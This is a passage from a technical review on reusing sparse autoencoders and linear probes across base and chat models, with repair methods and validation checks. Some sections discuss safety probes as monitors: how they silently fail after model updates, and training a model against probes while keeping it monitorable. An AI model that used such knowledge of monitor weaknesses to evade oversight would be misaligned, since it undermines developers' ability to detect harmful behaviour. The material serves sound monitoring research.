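Further training can give an SAE latents for content that the old model didn't have. The team that first tested base SAEs on Mistral-7B's chat model in 2024 also trained the base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations and compared it with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Even with the outlier tokens included, the further-trained SAE was about as good on explained variance and loss, and it used fewer latents per token.

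The team reduced the amount of data more than the number of training steps by using batches of 256 activations instead of 4,096. The SAE was trained on 0.6% as many tokens but received about 10% as many updates. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty, and didn't tune the settings.

They didn't test whether the latents stayed interpretable. A latent's direction can change while its place in the dictionary stays the same, so its old label may be wrong. The activations also came from the Pile, so the test doesn't show how well the SAE would work on conversations. Yeo and colleagues' further-trained SAEs did better than the originals on conversations, but that comparison doesn't show whether the old labels still applied.

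Another advantage of further training over realignment is that it can correct a transcoder for changes in the MLP itself. This requires training on the new MLP's inputs and outputs, using text that includes cases where those changes matter. Realignment only maps the new activations back to the old model's coordinates, so the transcoder still approximates the old MLP.

### Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries

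McDougall and colleagues used further training throughout Gemma Scope 2. They initialised each chat-model SAE with the weights of the corresponding base-model SAE, then trained it on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma chat models wrote the answers. The further training therefore matches both the model and the kind of text that people use the SAEs on.

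The team gives three reasons for not starting from scratch. Training converges faster, the number of active latents is more stable, and researchers can compare each chat SAE directly with its base version. That comparison depends on latents staying roughly the same, so someone comparing latent 500 in both SAEs should first check that its decoder direction hasn't moved much.

McDougall and colleagues say that this approach preserves interpretability, but the Mistral work they cite didn't test it. Their own interpretability scores are for SAEs trained on a base model. They also don't compare the chat SAEs with SAEs trained from scratch, or with the base SAEs applied to the same conversations. The approach is sensible given the evidence on text and model changes, but the paper doesn't show how much it helps.

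For most work on a model's behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active per token.

For a few dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a short phase of end-to-end training, which also penalises changes to the model's predictions:

loss = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much splicing changes the model's predictions. The factor α rescales KL to the same size as MSE, so β sets how much the predictions count. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) used this kind of loss for only the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens. This loss could help repair a mismatched SAE because it prioritizes errors that affect the model's output. But the paper tested it on SAEs already being trained on the right model.

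### Adapting the model to the SAE

Another option is to freeze the SAE and change the model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) spliced an SAE into a model and added LoRA adapters to the model's layers. They trained only the adapters, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to those of the original model.

Training on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the rise in loss caused by splicing in Gemma Scope's SAEs. The benefit was larger when several SAEs were spliced into Llama-3.1-8B at once. With seven SAEs, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. All of these SAEs had been trained on the models they were spliced into, so the results don't show how well the method would repair a mismatched SAE.

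For Gemma Scope, the team adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE received the same activations and produced the same latents and reconstruction as before, but the later layers had learned to work with its errors. The lower loss therefore doesn't mean that the SAE describes the activations better. An adapter on just the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement. Loss still rose on 37% of tokens.

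Adapting earlier layers as well, as Chen, Engels and Tegmark did with TopK SAEs, changes the activations themselves. The latents then describe the adapted model, which may work differently from the one the researcher wanted to understand. They acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses.

*Resa* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. It trains adapters around an SAE from a reasoning model so that the target model's activations become more like the reasoning model's, then removes the SAE. Adapting a chat model to its base model's SAE could likewise make the chat model's activations more like the base model's and hide what chat training added.

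### Retraining from scratch

Retraining is often the best repair for a probe if the labelled texts still exist. Alpman and Altun recommend it over transfer in that case because it takes little compute. They estimate that a transferred probe was worth at most 4 labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, about 20 on two other tasks and 57 on maths. Realignment is more useful when the labelled data has been deleted or can't be shared. If the labels describe the model's behaviour rather than the prompt, they have to be collected again from the new model.

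If a model is still training, developers can keep refitting the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this after every model update, starting from the probe's current weights and using the same labelled examples each time. For harmfulness, these were 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions. Even though the probe's score was part of the training signal, new probes could still detect the property in the final model about as well as in the original.

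For an SAE, retraining takes far more compute, and the new latents need new labels and can't be compared directly with the old ones. Retraining makes most sense when the two models differ so much that the old dictionary is a poor starting point, as may be true of Gemma v1 2B and its chat version, or when the researcher suspects that starting from the old latents makes the new SAE less likely to learn concepts specific to the new model.

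## How should a researcher check a tool before relying on it?

A mismatched tool gives no error message, so researchers have to look for the mismatch themselves. According to the SAELens home page, its SAEs work on any tensor with the right dimension. The first encoding example in the SAELens usage guide passes random numbers to a Gemma SAE and counts the active latents.

The nine checks below run roughly from least to most work. "Synthesis" marks a check that follows from published experiments but isn't in the guidance from library maintainers or dictionary developers. The order is also a synthesis.

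| Check | Fault it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the settings | Wrong model, layer, scaling or text length | Library guidance |
| 2. Reproduce the published scores | Loading and scaling bugs | Synthesis, using the releases' test methods |
| 3. Splice the true activation back in | A faulty hook | Synthesis, using a SAELens option |
| 4. Compare means and norms | Shifts and rescaling | Synthesis |
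| 5. Score token types separately | Errors hidden in an average | Published method |
| 6. Vary model and text separately | Blaming the wrong change | Synthesis, extending a published design |
| 7. Compare with a ceiling | Blaming the tool for missing information | Published method |
| 8. Test a probe at its threshold and against the text | False alarms, keyword matching | Published recommendation |
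| 9. Test the claim itself | Misleading labels | Published method |

### 1. Compare the settings

Researchers can check whether a tool matches the target setting using only the tool's configuration. In SAELens, an SAE's metadata includes the model's name, the hook point and the context size, which researchers should compare with those of the target setting. They should also find out how to scale the tool's input and whether its training data included start tokens. A good release states most of this. For each SAE, dams2005's *olmo-3-7b-think-saes* lists the layer, width, number of active latents, final training error and "Activation normalization: none".

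Training context length varies between SAE releases. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses some public SAEs trained on sequences of 2,049 tokens and others trained on sequences of 128. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs failed on sequences longer than 128 tokens. The paper's code also pins the exact revision of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library, so a later upgrade can't silently change the activations.

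If a tool's training data left out start tokens, the researcher should still keep the start token in the prompt, because later tokens attend to it, but leave it out of the tool's scores. Numerical precision is less likely to cause trouble. Lieberum and colleagues found that running their SAEs and models in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision made a negligible difference.

### 2. Reproduce the published scores

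Before testing a tool in the target setting, a researcher should run it on the model and kind of text it was trained on. If L0 and FVU don't match the published values, the loading code probably has a bug, such as dividing by a scale factor twice, and results from the target setting would be impossible to interpret.

The test has to follow the method of the tool's original evaluation. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out padding, start and end tokens. The first Gemma Scope release did the same. Short prompts would give better scores, because the reconstruction error of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B is close to zero at the first few tokens and then rises quickly. The kind of text also matters, since splicing in these SAEs raised the loss least on formulaic maths problems and most on multilingual parliamentary records.

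For a TopK SAE, the score to reproduce is the reconstruction error, because L0 is always about k and so can't reveal a problem. For a probe, the developer can save a few dozen prompts with their activations and scores. If the saved activations no longer give the saved scores, the probe has lost part of its preprocessing. If the scores match but newly extracted activations differ from the saved ones, the extraction code or the model has changed.

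### 3. Splice the true activation back in

Splicing tests depend on code that replaces one activation with another. A researcher can test that code by writing back the original activation and confirming that the loss stays the same, apart from rounding. The `use_error_term` option in SAELens does this by adding the SAE's error to its reconstruction. If the loss changes, the code may be writing to the wrong place or in the wrong format. For instance, some Hugging Face layers return a tuple with the activations as its first item.

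One test of the hook replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction plus its error term, which should leave the model's loss unchanged. The loss also stays the same if the hook never runs, so a second test writes zeros instead, which should make the loss much worse. Neither test shows that the SAE is suitable, because the error term cancels out the mistakes of any SAE, including one from the wrong layer, and the second test doesn't use the SAE.

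### 4. Compare means and norms

Next, the researcher runs the same tokens through the source and target models and compares the mean activation, the average norm and the norm at each token. The pattern of differences suggests a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same vector separates the two activations at every token | A shift |
| The norm changes by the same factor at every token | Rescaling |
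| All norms are nearly equal in one setting only | Activations taken after a normalisation layer |
| Norms match but directions differ at most tokens | Wrong layer, rotation or new content |
| Only a few tokens differ greatly | Outlier tokens |

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* assumes that any change in a frozen SAE's latents reflects a real change in the model's representations. To help test this with the same data, a researcher could add the average shift in activations from the original model to the fine-tuned one to the original model's activations, then encode the result with the frozen SAE.

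If adding the same shift at every token changes a latent as much as fine-tuning did, that shift is enough to explain the change. The shift may still affect behaviour, but because it doesn't vary with the text, it is weak evidence that the model now uses the concept in the latent's label on particular texts.

### 5. Score token types separately

Averages over all tokens can hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on ten models and found that in the middle layers, 70–99.9% of the variance was along a single direction, because of massive activations. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so the error on everything else is roughly

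FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

where w is the direction's share of the variance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Researchers therefore also need to check later tokens for outliers.

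Among public releases, total FVU was within about 5% of the error outside the direction for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but it understated that error by a factor of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Qwen-Scope (medians). Qwen-Scope's developers removed activations with extreme norms during training but did not publish their cutoff. The paper tested cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each excluded about 0.8% of activations and reduced the understatement to a factor of about 1.03, so the exact cutoff mattered little here.

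It helps to report FVU and L0 separately for ordinary tokens, template tokens and outliers, as well as overall. FVU doesn't work for the start token, whose activation is the same in every text and so has no variance to explain. Squared error divided by the activation's squared length is a better measure there.

### 6. Vary model and text separately

To find out whether a new model or new text caused a drop in quality, the researcher needs to test four combinations:

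| | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Source setting | Effect of text alone |
| Chat model | Effect of model alone | Target setting |

All four combinations of model (base or chat) and text (documents or conversations) are necessary because the effects of changing the model and changing the text may not add up. If switching from documents to conversations raises FVU by 0.02 on the base model and by 0.08 on the chat model, testing only the base model would make the change of text look harmless. Galichin and colleagues measured three of these combinations but left out the chat model on documents.

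In the persona study by Wang and colleagues, running the base model on the same conversations would have helped separate the two changes. This control isn't perfect, because a base model has had little or no training on chat templates. Testing the conversations with and without the template would show how much that matters.

### 7. Compare with a ceiling

A low score in the target setting doesn't always mean that the tool has failed, because the information may be harder to detect there with any tool. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input can predict:

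share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, the model must estimate how much their true effects differ. When the data changed, the variance explained by a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 64% to 40%. But the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, and the floor rose from 1% to 9%, so the probe's share of the range between them rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information about the answer, and the model still represented most of what was available.

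For a safety probe, a text-only classifier can serve as the floor and a new probe trained on the target model as the ceiling. On XSTest, Tsatsos reported an AUC of 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, 0.926 for a probe moved from Qwen2.5-14B to its chat version, and 0.951 for a new probe. The transferred probe therefore achieved 0.198/0.223, or 89%, of the new probe's gain over the text-only classifier. This is only a rough adaptation of Garg's formula, because the formula uses explained variance and AUC is compressed near 1.

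A new probe can replace the old one, so comparing the two is most useful when a researcher has labels for a few updates and wants to know whether the old probe is safe to reuse on the others. For an SAE, the easiest ceiling to obtain is an SAE that the developer has already trained on the target model. The comparison is fair only if the two SAEs have similar L0 values.

The text the ceiling was trained on also matters. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat-model SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat template, so these SAEs match the model but not real conversations. The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 match both.

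### 8. Test a probe at its threshold and against the text

Along with a probe's AUC, a researcher should report its false-positive rate at the old threshold, which shows how many false alarms the probe would raise if nobody adjusted the threshold. The researcher should also report recall after resetting the threshold to give the intended false-positive rate, which shows how well the probe still separates the classes.

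Confirming a low false-positive rate requires many harmless examples. If none of 300 harmless prompts triggers an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence).

Tsatsos recommends testing a text-only classifier on the same prompts as the probe, including prompts from at least one dataset the probe wasn't trained on. His best text-only classifier was a logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters, which is simple to train and doesn't need access to the model. If the classifier does as well as the probe, there's little reason to use the probe, because the classifier isn't affected by updates to the model. Garg compared the results of four well-known probing studies of language models with what the input text alone predicts, and found that the text largely explained some of the results.

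### 9. Test the claim itself

The final check depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. To show that a probe catches attacks, the researcher needs to test it on labelled examples like those in deployment. The lack of a latent for a concept in an SAE trained on the base model isn't enough to show that the chat model lacks that concept, and a probe trained on the chat model would be a better test. To show that a latent has a certain meaning, the researcher should look at which texts activate it in the target model and then intervene on it.

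In the tutorial *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, Wu (2024) took a time-travel latent from an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and added 100 times its decoder vector to the chat model's activations. When asked whether poodles or doodles are cuter, the model described the doodle's origin as "Space-travel, time-travel or a blend". The direction evidently has the same effect in the chat model as in the base model. But this was one prompt with no control, and it doesn't show that the latent is active on text about time travel. A stronger test would use many prompts and compare the result with random directions of the same length.

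Interventions can also mislead, including the common method of finding important latents by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the loss rises. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that, across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Several latents together reconstruct the dominant direction, and their components in other directions cancel out. Removing one latent breaks this cancellation, which raises the loss even if the latent means nothing on its own.

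To avoid this, the paper excluded latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which removed less than 4% of each dictionary. After this exclusion, 77.5–96% of the top 50 latents had a counterpart. The exclusion also improved steering, raising the share of successful attempts to switch Pythia-1.4B between "is" and "are" from 0% to 31.9%.

### The Gemma 2 9B example

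In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a Hugging Face post, ShayanShamsi described a typical mismatch and asked whether it was normal. The user had run a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 latents and a stated L0 of 68, on the chat model. The SAE had 5,245 active latents on the first of 83 tokens and mostly between 60 and 150 on the rest.

A maintainer from Google replied that it was. Chat models generally have larger activation norms, so more latents become active in an SAE trained on the base model. The checks above help test this explanation.

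**Settings.** The SAE's name contains "pt", for pretrained, so the model doesn't match.

The user counted only latents with a strength above 1, whereas the published L0 counts every nonzero latent. The user's stricter rule can only lower the count, so it can't explain why the numbers were too high.

**Token types.** The first token raises the average number of active latents. With it, the mean is 167, about 2.5 times the stated L0 of 68. Without it, the mean is 105, which is still 54% above the stated L0, and 76 of the 82 remaining tokens have more than 68 active latents.

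Wu applied the same counting rule in the SAE's original setting, the base version of Gemma 2 2B on which it was trained. The SAE has a stated L0 of 71. The first token had 7,017 active latents, and the other 13 averaged 72. The huge first-token count occurs even with the right model because the SAE's training data left out start tokens, so it is not a sign of a chat-model mismatch. But the 54% excess on later tokens has no equivalent in Wu's results.

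Wu used a smaller model and a single short prompt, so running the same 83 tokens through the base version of Gemma 2 9B would be a better control. It would also show whether the text contributed to the count. In the user's output, the count averaged 95 over the 20 tokens after the first and 121 over the last 22, so it depends on position or content as well as the model.

To test the maintainer's explanation, the user could measure how much larger the norms of the chat model's activations are on these tokens, divide the activations by that factor and count the active latents again. If the count falls to the base model's level, the difference in scale is enough to explain the excess. Rescaling lowered L0 in Lieberum and colleagues' test, which supports the explanation.

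An L0 of 105 doesn't show whether the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations well. Google also released SAEs trained on the chat model for three layers, including layer 20, so the user could compare the two SAEs' FVU on those activations or use the chat SAE instead.

### Scores that mislead on their own

Several common scores can look good even when a tool isn't working properly:

| Score | Why it can mislead | What to report with it |
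|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Deleting the activation does so much damage that large errors barely lower the score | Rise in loss and FVU |
| Total variance explained | One direction can supply nearly all the variance | FVU without outliers |
| AUC | It stays the same when all scores shift together | False-positive rate and recall at a fixed threshold |
| Cosine between directions | A probe may ignore the part that rotated, or respond strongly to a small change | The probe's results on labelled examples |
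| Perplexity | It measures the model's predictions, not its activations | FVU and correlations for individual latents |
| Interpretability score | Partly random SAEs can score equally well | Interventions in the target model |

Tsatsos's probes, for example, kept their AUC despite large rotations, and some latents in Duan's compressed models became unreliable while perplexity barely changed.

Interpretability scores usually measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, one partly random SAE design matched fully trained SAEs on an automated version of this test. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

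### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict which ones would lose accuracy. His predictor uses only information available before anyone tests the updated model:

- the model, task, layer and type of update
- the probe's AUC, recall and calibration on the original model
- the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes' averages and the length of the probe's weight vector

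Duan trained several standard models, including random forests and gradient boosting, to predict the change in AUC. He compared them with lookup tables, which simply give the average change in similar cases, such as all probes at the same layer after the same update. The scores are Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ranking:

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
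|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 | +0.09 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 | +0.14 |

The predictor was better in all four tests, and in three of them by more than the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. If a team could recheck only 30% of its probes, choosing them with the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than choosing them with the alternatives.

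These margins may be too optimistic. Duan compared the best of several predictors and feature sets with the best of eight lookup tables, so the predictor had more chances to do well by luck. Some of the supposedly new updates also had near-copies in the training data. When he left out the LoRA family, the merged versions of the same adapters remained, and they damaged almost exactly the same probes. A predictor could learn from these near-copies, while a lookup table based on the update's name could not. Most of the predictive power came from basic facts about each case. In a separate comparison, these facts alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other features raised it only to 0.70.

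The hardest test for a new user is probably a model that the predictor wasn't trained on, and the predictor had its smallest margin there. Duan had only two models, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

Even a good ranking doesn't show whether a particular probe still works. In the same comparison, the predicted change in AUC was off by about 0.024 on average, which is large next to the median LoRA loss of 0.037. The predictor also estimates only AUC, so it can't detect the shifted thresholds that Shire and Kim found. Duan describes it as "triage, not certification." It can help a team decide which probes to test first, but a probe with low predicted risk still needs testing before anyone relies on it.
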